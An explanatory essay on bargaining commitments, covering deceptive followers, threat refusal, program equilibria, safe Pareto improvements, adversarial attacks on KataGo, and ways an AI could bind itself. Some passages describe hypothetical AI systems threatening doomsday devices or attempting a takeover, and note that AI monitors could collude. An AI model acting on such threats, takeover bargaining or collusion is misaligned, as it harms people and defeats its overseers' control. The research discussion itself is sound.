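Bargainers who meet repeatedly may be able to limit the damage. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025), two players divide a new sum in every period and can pay to commit to a demand. Incompatible commitments cause a conflict, which destroys that period's sum. If neither player commits, they repeat the division from the most recent period that had no conflict, so a concession today can weaken a player for a long time. Even so, the game has equilibria in which patient players lose almost nothing, provided that the cost of committing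 is very small. A conflict in this game destroys only one period's sum, however, and the players can choose again in the next period.

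## The case that an adaptive player can refuse to follow

Every advantage of commitment described so far depends on someone yielding, and so does Kokotajlo's race to bind first. Some theorists therefore argue that commitment beats only a narrow kind of adaptive player, one that takes its opponent's commitment as given and makes its best response.

A mean-based learner best-responds to the record of the leader's past moves, as *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes, so an informed leader need only repeat its best commitment to get it to follow. The learner never considers whether the leader would have played differently against another kind of opponent. A player that does consider this can refuse to follow in several ways.

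### Followers who look ahead

When a leader has to infer the follower's payoffs from its replies, a follower who expects to meet the leader again can accept losses now to mislead the leader about those payoffs.

In the game with U and D, the leader's best commitment is an even mixture, which gives it 2.5 and the follower 0.5. The follower would like the leader to play D more often, because R gives the follower 1 against D and nothing against U. Suppose the leader tries various mixtures and watches the replies, and the follower plays R only when the leader uses U at most 1 per cent of the time, and L otherwise. A follower who lost 99 by playing R against U and gained 1 by playing it against D would honestly behave this way. The leader can get at most 1 when the follower plays L, but it gets 2.01 by playing U 1 per cent of the time, so it settles on that mixture. The follower now averages 0.99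 instead of 0.5.

The follower gives up points by keeping up the pretence while the leader is still testing. When the leader plays U 5 per cent of the time, the follower averages 0.05 points a round by playing L, when it could average 0.95 by playing R. Over ten such rounds it gives up 9 points, which it earns back within 19 rounds of the new arrangement.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agency can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher raids one of them. The poacher loses 1 if he meets the patrol. Depending on black-market prices, a successful raid gains him either 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, or 1 in both areas. Against a poacher who values area 1 more, the agency does best by patrolling it three-quarters of the time, which gives him an average of 0 and the agency 0.5. Against a poacher who values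 the areas equally, the agency splits its time evenly and averages 0. A poacher who values area 1 more therefore pretends to value them equally, so that the agency splits its time evenly. He then raids area 1 and averages 1, while the agency's average against him falls to 0.

The agency can counter this by tilting the even split slightly towards area 1. A poacher with equal prices then prefers area 2, and the agency loses only 0.005 of a point against him. An impostor would have to raid area 2 to pass as this poacher, and would lose a third of a point on average, so he stops pretending. Such countermeasures can be hard to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating the best one is generally NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise among patrol plans and insists on a policy that gives nobody a reason to pretend.

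A follower who can imitate any payoffs has far more power. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, proved that such a follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower gives its chosen reply when the leader plays the intended strategy, and otherwise the reply that hurts the leader most. They also show that the follower can always make this behaviour look like the result of ordinary payoffs, and can quickly work out which payoffs it gains most by imitating. In the game with U and D the maximin is 1, so the leader has little protection.

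Deception can also help both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma, the follower can act as if mutual cooperation were its favourite outcome. The leader then commits to cooperating, and both get 3 instead of 1 with the payoffs used earlier. The follower must keep giving up the 5 it could get by defecting.

The leader's best defence against a follower that tries to mislead it is to learn slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that the follower values each round at γ times the round before, where γ is less than 1. If the leader waits *D* rounds before using each of the follower's replies, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the follower can gain at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) by misleading it. With γ at 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05. The follower won't give up more than that in any round, so its replies are nearly honest.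 Haghtalab and colleagues designed learning methods for the leader that tolerate the remaining errors. In patrol games, the leader's total loss from not knowing the payoffs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a term that depends on the follower's patience.

That allowance can be large. With γ at 0.99, the leader would have to wait more than 750 rounds to get the same protection. Misrepresentation thus works best for a patient follower facing an impatient leader. It does nothing against a leader that already knows the payoffs or can no longer change its policy.

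### Refusing to reward threats

Column can't mislead a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel, but it can adopt a standing policy of holding against anyone who removes the wheel to make Column yield. If Row learns of this policy in time, it expects 1 from removing the wheel and 2.25, its mixed-equilibrium payoff, from keeping it. Row therefore keeps the wheel, and Column never has to carry out its policy.

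Refusing to give in leads to a collision if Row bound itself before hearing of Column's policy, or would bind itself whatever Column did. Let *r* be the share of Rows for which either is true. A Column that always gives in gets 1.5, because every Row then has a reason to bind itself. A Column that always refuses averages 2.25 − 1.25*r*, which is better as long as *r* is below 60 per cent. But if a collision scores −100, refusing is better only if *r* is below 1.4 per cent.

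Column can reduce this danger by refusing only some of the time. The discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the example of splitting $10 with a rock that has "$9" written on it and can't lower its demand. A person who accepts 55 per cent of the time still gets some money on average, but the rock averages only $4.95. An even split would give each side $5, so a player who could get one would gain nothing by becoming such a rock.

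In Chicken, Column can make binding earn Row less than keeping the wheel by holding against a bound Row only slightly more often than it would in the mixed equilibrium. At exactly the equilibrium rate, Row earns the same either way.

| Payoff from a crash | Column must hold more often than | Always refusing beats giving in if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 60 per cent |
| −10 | 4.2 per cent | 11 per cent |
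| −100 | 0.49 per cent | 1.4 per cent |

Occasional refusal, at about the rates in the second column, does better than giving in as long as *r* is below 75 per cent, no matter how bad a crash would be. It is by far the more attractive policy when a crash would be a disaster. But it still requires Column to risk that disaster after yielding has become the better choice.

The policy also needs a definition of a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), argues that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not to threats. He says an agent that does worse than a rock should generally behave like one. But a single commitment can contain both an offer and a threat, like Row's rule of copying Column's move. If Column ignored every commitment Row made, it would lose the 3 it could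 get under that rule.

Column might ask whether Row would still have bound itself if it had known that this wouldn't change Column's behaviour. A driver whose steering failed by accident passes this test, but one who removed the wheel to win does not. Column can yield to the first driver without encouraging others to bind themselves, because that driver didn't choose to lose control. However, the test gives Row a reason to stage an accident.

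The test also doesn't settle which side is in the right. A bank might vow to burn its money if anyone robs it, and a robber might vow to burn the bank if it refuses to pay. Both threaten something they would rather not do, purely to influence the other. To call one deterrence and the other extortion, we need a view about what each was entitled to beforehand. Two players with different views can each regard the other as the aggressor, as Kokotajlo's two AI systems did when they met, because they defined a fair share differently.

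Someone in the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* raises the more basic objection that the target and the threatener both have to decide whether their behaviour should depend on the other's. If Column gains by being known to hold firm whatever Row does, Row also gains by being known to commit whatever Column's policy is, and nothing in the payoffs gives Column's commitment priority over Row's.

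### Programs that read each other

Each player's policy can also depend directly on the other's policy. In a version that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out in 2004, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses a move. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

For a prisoner's dilemma with only one round, a suitable program is very short:

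```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit it, each program's text matches the other's, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable, even though a leader who could commit only to an action would do best by defecting. This requires no unusual theory of rational choice, as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, because each player's choice of program causes the other program to behave differently.

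Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*. A program equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided that each gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1, so the payoffs can be 3 each, or 4.2 for Row and 1.2 for Column. In the unequal case, the two programs recognise each other. Row's then defects 60 per cent of the time and Column's always cooperates, while both defect against any other program. Column would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so it has no reason to switch.

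The theorem thus makes fair outcomes possible without favouring them. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in single actions is also a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, as are a program that always holds in Chicken and one that always yields. If Row expects Column to submit a program that best-responds, Row can still submit "hold" and get 3.5.

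Comparing texts is also a brittle way to recognise a partner, since two copies of the short program that differ by one blank space will defect against each other. A more robust program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots find the proofs and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other.

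All this assumes that each program can read the other in full. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and it also led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs spread. They warn, however, that AI agents meant to check each other's work could use the same means to collude.

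Conditional programs don't necessarily protect players who bargain over shares either. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before they can verify what the other has done. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the two demands turn out to be incompatible. But the other system could then safely demand more, so each has a reason to leave the clause out.

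### Choosing as if one hadn't learned

The last way to refuse is to be updateless about the other side's commitment, which means keeping the policy that looked best before learning of it. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, illustrates this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, they pay you 1,000 dollars, but only if you would have paid on heads. Paying after you have seen heads only loses you money, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth 450 dollars on average, so an updateless player pays.

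Column's position in Chicken is similar. Once Column sees that Row's wheel is missing, it does better by 0.5 if it yields. Before the start, a policy of holding may have been better, because it would have given most Rows a reason to keep their wheels. An updateless Column would therefore hold against a bound Row, even though no device forces it to. This helps only if Row can predict Column better than chance, because otherwise Column's policy doesn't affect what Row does.

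Soto objects that this requires Column to make less use of what it learns. A player that responds to the other's move can avoid a collision, but the other player can exploit its responses. Ignoring the other's move makes a player harder to exploit but may leave it fixed on the wrong course. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on doesn't avoid this tradeoff. An opponent can exploit that decision too if it depends on the facts, and if it doesn't, the player has still committed in advance.

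The result then depends on what the player believed at the start. In the first row of the table above, always refusing is better than giving in only if fewer than 60 per cent of Rows would bind regardless. An updateless Column has to choose based on an early guess about that share. It could plan to give in if it found that most Rows would bind regardless, but then Rows would have a reason to look that way. Two updateless drivers can also both guess wrong. By the calculation in the previous section, binding is worthwhile for a driver who thinks the other will bind less than 5/7 of the time. If both think so, both will hold their course. Soto adds that thinking about the other player is a way of learning about it, which is one reason commitment races can reward haste.

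Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they react to whatever they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. In his view, information could hurt them only if some other agent were willing to accept a loss to punish them for having it. Soto agreed that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information but said that this did not solve the problem. An updateless agent must still decide beforehand which of its actions will depend on which facts, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. He knew of no convincing argument that highly capable agents would start from beliefs that let them coordinate.

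Another commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent would ignore some observations but always act on the results of its own reasoning, so it would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between observation and reasoning. Even if they could, agents that didn't keep to the compromise could exploit those that did.

Greater intelligence may not solve this. Soto notes that improving a Go program makes it better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself. More capable agents will find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share. It is also unclear which kind of agent would last. Updateless agents rely heavily on their early beliefs and may not survive being wrong, while agents that always respond to what they find may lose their resources to bullies. Both sides in the exchange were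 arguing about imagined agents, and neither had tests to settle the question.

### Keeping the demands and softening the crash

If players can't rule out collisions, they can try to make them less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how players bargain that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out the formal theory in 2022. Safe Pareto improvements are the subject of DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

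Softening the crash in Chicken helps the drivers only if they can commit to yielding as often as they did before. Suppose padded bumpers raise the payoff from a crash from 1 to 1.4. If both drivers go on yielding half the time, their average rises from 2.25 to 2.35. But the padding makes holding more attractive. In the new mixed equilibrium, each driver yields only one time in six, they crash in 69 per cent of plays, and both average 1.75.

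The agenda applies this to two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. System A demands a 50 per cent share. System B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B sets off the device. Now suppose each system adds a clause to its program. If the other program lacks such a clause, the system behaves as before. If both programs have one, each system still makes its original demand, but when the demands clash it proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.

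Suppose the doomsday outcome is worth 0 to each system and the takeover contest is worth 20. The clause raises both payoffs from 0 to 20, and it doesn't require A and B to agree on what is fair or to lower their demands. If A had planned to demand only 20 per cent, the two would have reached a deal and the clause would have changed nothing.

A *surrogate goal* works in a similar way. The target of a possible threat comes to care about something it previously didn't mind losing, and responds to threats against that thing as it would to threats against what it originally valued. If the surrogate is slightly easier to threaten, a threatener will choose it instead. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, the target's original interests don't suffer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished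 work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017.

Even so, a player may have reason to refuse a change that would benefit everyone. The problem with the bumpers can return earlier, because a system that expects conflict to do little harm may start with a higher demand. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that each side should take part only if the other's demand is the same as it would have been without the change. To check this, each side must verify what the other would have done in a situation that never arose. The two sides may also prefer different improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rely on commitments the players can verify only afterwards, and show that in some settings it is computationally hard to tell whether such an improvement exists.

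A hasty early commitment could also rule out these arrangements. If B's designers had made its doomsday threat unconditional, B could not add the clause later. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but isn't confident enough to rely on that. The agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would interfere with these improvements.

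### Adaptation or commitment by the other side

A patient follower who misleads a learning leader is still adapting. The followers that Haghtalab and colleagues study look further ahead than a player who best-responds to each round, but they don't commit to anything.

A Column that holds against a bound Row gives up the higher payoff it could get at that moment by yielding. In Schelling's terms, Column has fixed a course of reaction in advance, which makes its policy a threat. The two drivers have swapped roles, because Column now leads with a rule for responding and Row follows when it decides whether to keep its wheel. The short program for the prisoner's dilemma is also a commitment, as is the promise to drive as if the bumpers weren't padded.

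Updatelessness is harder to classify. DiGiovanni counts the decision to become updateless as a commitment. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* reads the decision theories popular on that forum in a similar way, and suggests that their defenders and academic decision theorists have been talking past each other. The defenders reply that an ideal agent needs no binding device, because it already acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. On that view, Row can't commit first by throwing out its wheel, because Column's policy was already in force.

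But Column's policy can deter Row only if Row knows about it, just as failed brakes can deter another driver only if that driver knows about them. And if Row is the same kind of agent as Column, Row's policy of throwing out the wheel was also in force all along.

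## Which games reward a predictable player and which punish one

Whether predictability helps a player depends on how the opponent's best response affects that player. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always throws rock is paper, so the predictable player loses every round. In chicken, the best response to a driver who has visibly removed the steering wheel is to swerve, which gives that driver the highest payoff in the game.

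### Pure conflict

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time and average zero.

If Row commits to heads, Column shows tails and Row loses 1 every round. If Row commits to showing heads with probability *p*, it averages 2*p* − 1 when Column shows heads and 1 − 2*p* when Column shows tails. Column picks whichever is worse for Row, so Row averages −|2*p* − 1|. That is −0.2 at 60 per cent heads, −0.02 at 51 per cent and 0 at 50 per cent. No commitment gets Row more than the 0 it averages in equilibrium.

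In the game with U and D, the leader gained because it could steer the follower to the column the leader preferred. Row can't do this here, because Column's best reply is always the one that hurts Row most. The same is true of any *constant-sum game*, in which the two payoffs add up to the same total whatever the players do. The leader's value in such a game is the most it could guarantee itself against any opponent, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this equals its equilibrium payoff.

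A leader facing a no-regret learner can't escape this limit by varying its play over time. The proof by Deng and colleagues is short:

1. After *T* rounds, count how often the leader played each action, and treat those frequencies as a mixed strategy.
2. The learner could have played its best single reply to that mixture in every round. Because it has no regret, it earned at least that much, minus an amount that grows more slowly than *T*.
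3. The payoffs add up to a constant, so the leader got at most what the mixture earns against the reply that is worst for the leader, plus the same small amount. No mixture earns more than the leader's value *V* against its worst reply, so the leader's total is at most *VT* plus that amount.

If the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies is at most 100, the leader can't win more than 0.01 a round on average.

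In an earlier example, a leader following a preset timetable earned almost 1 a round against a mean-based learner, in a game where the leader's value was 0. Suppose Row tries this in matching pennies by showing heads for 500 rounds and then tails for 500. The learner soon settles on tails, and Row loses about 500 points. When Row switches, tails is still far ahead in the learner's running totals, so the learner keeps showing it and Row wins back the roughly 500 points it lost setting up the manipulation.

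### The attacks on KataGo

Go is also pure conflict, but the players take turns and both see the whole board. A perfect player would therefore not need to randomise and could safely publish its entire program. Nobody has such a program, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Real programs make mistakes, and a program that never changes gives its opponents time to find those mistakes.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and it chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

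The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights. It started with random moves against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions once it won often enough.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program.

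Researchers trained another adversary with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

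The adversary plays Go so poorly that even human amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had introduced in December 2022, was to start a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They then trained adversaries against the defended programs.

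| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97 per cent |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply. The December 2023 network lost only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the research. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. All of the adversaries in the table used some version of the ring. In an online discussion, KataGo's developer pointed out that rings can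 differ in so many ways that an adversary has little reason to look further once it finds one that works. A defender that has studied some rings may therefore misjudge a new one.

In the nine-round experiment, whichever program had trained last usually won. With enough search, the defender learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 per cent of the time, and then the next adversary usually learned to beat the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. They suggest, among other things, updating the defence while opponents are looking for weaknesses, so that the target is no longer fixed. These 2024 results appear to be the latest published tests, so it is unclear how newer KataGo networks would do.

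### What the follower stands to lose

Row's best commitment in matching pennies gains nothing over the equilibrium, while in Chicken it gains 1.25 over the mixed equilibrium. We can split each Chicken payoff into two parts to see where the 1.25 comes from. One is the average of the two drivers' payoffs, which they have in common. The other is how far each driver's payoff is above or below that average, which is pure conflict.

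| Outcome | Common part | Row's conflict part | Column's conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Row holds | 2.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Only Column holds | 2.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Both hold | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Row has committed to holding. If Column yields instead of holding too, the conflict part of its payoff falls by 1, but it avoids a crash, which would lower the common part by 1.5. Column is therefore better off by 0.5 if it yields. In matching pennies, the common part is zero in every outcome, so Column has no such reason to give way.

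The prisoner's dilemma used in earlier sections has the same common part as Chicken, with cooperating in place of yielding, but the conflict is larger. A player who defects alone gains 2.5 at the other's expense instead of 1. That outweighs the 1.5 that both lose when both defect, so in a single round Column defects whatever Row has committed to. If the gain were only 0.25, both players would yield without any pressure, and Row would have nothing to gain from binding itself.

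| Stake in who gives way | Row's payoff without commitment | Row's payoff with its best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 (Chicken) | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 1 | 1 |

With this common part, commitment helps only when the stake is between 0.5 and 1.5. The players then have something to fight over, but each would lose more in a fight than the stake is worth.

Once Row has committed to holding, its own payoff from a crash doesn't matter. If a crash gave Row −100 and Column still got 1, Column would still yield and Row would still get 3.5. But if Column's payoff from a crash rose from 1 to 1.6, Column would rather crash than yield, and holding, now Row's best commitment, would become a mistake.

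### The car that always stops

A player can also commit visibly and credibly to the wrong action. A self-driving car that stops for every pedestrian has in effect committed to yielding, so anyone who knows this can walk out in front of it. In the Chicken table, the car then gets 1.5 every time.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of this kind. The pedestrian gives way to a human driver. In his summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians usually do this even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver might be drunk or distracted. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, when he put a self-driving car into the model, the pedestrian claimed the right to cross and won.

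A small risk of being hit is enough to produce the first result. Suppose being hit gives the pedestrian −100 and the other payoffs are those in the Chicken table. The pedestrian then gains by stepping out only if the driver fails to stop in fewer than about 1 in 200 encounters. Human drivers therefore benefit from being unreliable, much like the driver in Schelling's story who floors the accelerator. A self-driving car with better sensors and brakes loses this advantage because it is more certain to stop.

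Millard-Ball expected self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres, where pedestrians would cross at will and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane. The cars might also cut in front of each other, since each could count on the other to brake. He thought cities could respond by fencing off the pavements and cracking down on jaywalking, or by giving more streets over to pedestrians. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that the model assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are self-driving. Pedestrians who can't tell still have to allow for a human driver.

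The little evidence on whether pedestrians behave this way is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists an Australian survey of 493 people who were more willing to cross in front of self-driving cars than human-driven ones in risky situations, and a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles in which 60 participants hesitated longer in front of self-driving cars. Neither study observed people in real traffic, where pedestrians could learn from experience how the cars behave.

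The robotaxis now on the road don't always stop, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen cases in which Waymo cars drove on as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Fowler would take one step off the kerb and wait to see whether the car stopped. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person means to cross, such as forward motion. A car that follows this rule yields to people who keep walking but not necessarily to people who take one step and wait, so a pedestrian has to take a bigger risk to get priority. Fowler was one man testing the cars at his own crossing, so his results don't show how often they fail to stop in general.

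Waymo has since made its cars more forceful. Its product director Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", and that it couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco otherwise. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that used to wait politely at stop signs but now go around a stopped delivery truck even if that means crossing a double yellow line. One pedestrian said a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he passed in front of it.

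Waymo's change fits Millard-Ball's argument that unconditional yielding puts a car at a disadvantage, but it doesn't confirm his account of how pedestrians behave. The reason Ludwick gave was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and many of Bindley's examples involve other vehicles. Waymo itself reports 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. That figure doesn't compare the old driving style with the new one, so we can't tell from it whether assertiveness has made the cars less safe.

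A car may be able to deter pedestrians without seriously endangering them. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the *Sequential Chicken* model with a real automated vehicle and human participants. In the model, which *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) traces to earlier work by Fox and colleagues, the car and the pedestrian can each slow down or keep going. The car can deter the pedestrian with a tiny risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. In the Chicken table, a pedestrian facing a car that is sure to yield gains only 0.5 more by pushing ahead than by yielding too, so discomfort that lowers the pedestrian's payoff by more than 0.5 would remove the incentive to push ahead.

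The model fitted the participants' behaviour well, and Soni and Fox think people may have been protecting their personal space as well as avoiding a collision. But the experiment took place under safety constraints, and people in a hurry on a real street might tolerate more discomfort.

### A test for any contest

We can judge a fixed policy by assuming that the opponent knows it and chooses its own best reply, then comparing the fixed player's resulting payoff with what that player could expect without committing. The table makes this comparison for examples from this section and earlier ones. For Chicken, it uses the mixed equilibrium as the alternative to committing.

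| Fixed policy | Other side's best reply | Payoff from the policy | Payoff if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in matching pennies | Tails | −1 | 0 |
| Even mixture in matching pennies | Either | 0 | 0 |
| Holding in Chicken | Yield | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Yielding in Chicken | Hold | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding terminal A 70 per cent of the time | Attack terminal B | −0.7 | −0.83 |

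The second column has to come from the other side's payoffs, including how bad a clash would be for it. If every action does badly on its own, a mixture of actions may still do well, as in the patrol example.

A policy that passes the test is worth advertising, but if it fails, changing it is better than hiding it, because an opponent may find the same weakness in another policy. Wang and colleagues report that people have beaten FineArt, a Go program whose code is not public, with the ring attack, which the adversary discovered by playing KataGo.

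## Whether an AI could bind itself, and what it would gain

An AI system can be fixed and predictable without being committed. A driver in a game of chicken can commit by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view, but a computer program has nothing comparable to throw away. Its owner can copy it, edit it or run a different one, usually without leaving any sign visible to outsiders.

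In Schelling's house sale, the seller could try to get a third party to release the buyer from his bet. An AI system faces a similar difficulty, and the third party is often its developer. Someone who faces a demand from the system can ask the developer to change it, if the developer is able to. The other side therefore needs to know that the program it has examined is the one running, and that nobody will retrain, replace or override it before the commitment falls due.

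### Ways of binding a program

The simplest method is to publish the program. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that another player can learn almost nothing from reading the weights, because they have no readable structure and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Someone who has the weights can run a copy and watch what it does, much as the adversary that beat KataGo did with KataGo's network. But this shows only how the system behaves in the situations they test.

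People can read source code, but Lin and colleagues note that no method can work out what every possible program will do. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but attempts to analyse it failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. A developer could avoid this problem by having a short, readable program make one decision without the neural network. Even then, publishing the program doesn't prove that the developer is using it, or will still be using it tomorrow.

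Special hardware can supply part of that proof. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner read or alter it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that this hardware can also give outsiders cryptographic proof of which code it is running, so a user could check that a model is the promised one before dealing with it. The paper cites tests in which the protection slowed NVIDIA's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent. It also lists attacks that have extracted secrets from such hardware through side effects, such as the timing of memory access.

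The proof covers only what happens inside the sealed area. The owner can still unplug the machine and start another one. The commitment holds only if the sealed program has something no replacement would have, such as the only key to an account, or if someone other than the owner controls the machine.

Schlegel and Sun focus mainly on a different commitment, the promise to forget. A person selling secret information can't let a buyer inspect it first, because the buyer would then have no reason to pay. But if the buyer sends an AI agent that provably deletes what it has learned unless the sale goes through, the seller can show the agent everything. Deletion could also protect a bargainer from ultimatums. An agent bound in advance to delete any ultimatum it received would be as safe as the earlier bargainer who arranged not to hear one. Schlegel and Sun work this out in theory and don't test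 it on real agents.

A developer can also train a disposition into a model, such as refusing a certain kind of demand. The other side can test for it, but the result may depend on how the test describes the situation. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on stories about high-stakes conflicts, each structured as a simple game. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average. When the models saw only the payoffs, with no story, both sides defected about 91 per cent of the time. Yet when the researchers repeated a sample of the stories, the models made their usual choice in 92 per cent of runs. Testing a model on a familiar description can therefore make it look more dependable than it is.

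Even a robust disposition lasts only until the developer changes or withdraws the model. Cobben and colleagues couldn't repeat their tests on two of the 15 models because the providers had withdrawn them. A model normally can't change its own weights, but its developer can, and so can undo this kind of commitment. Kokotajlo's worry about systems that bind themselves by rewriting their own code applies only to systems with the access to do so.

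*Self-executing contracts* could take this power away from the developer. Such a contract is a program that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single owner can stop it. It works like the house buyer's bet, but without a third party who could be persuaded to cancel it. In Chicken, a system could bind itself to hold by depositing a large enough sum, which it would forfeit if it yielded.

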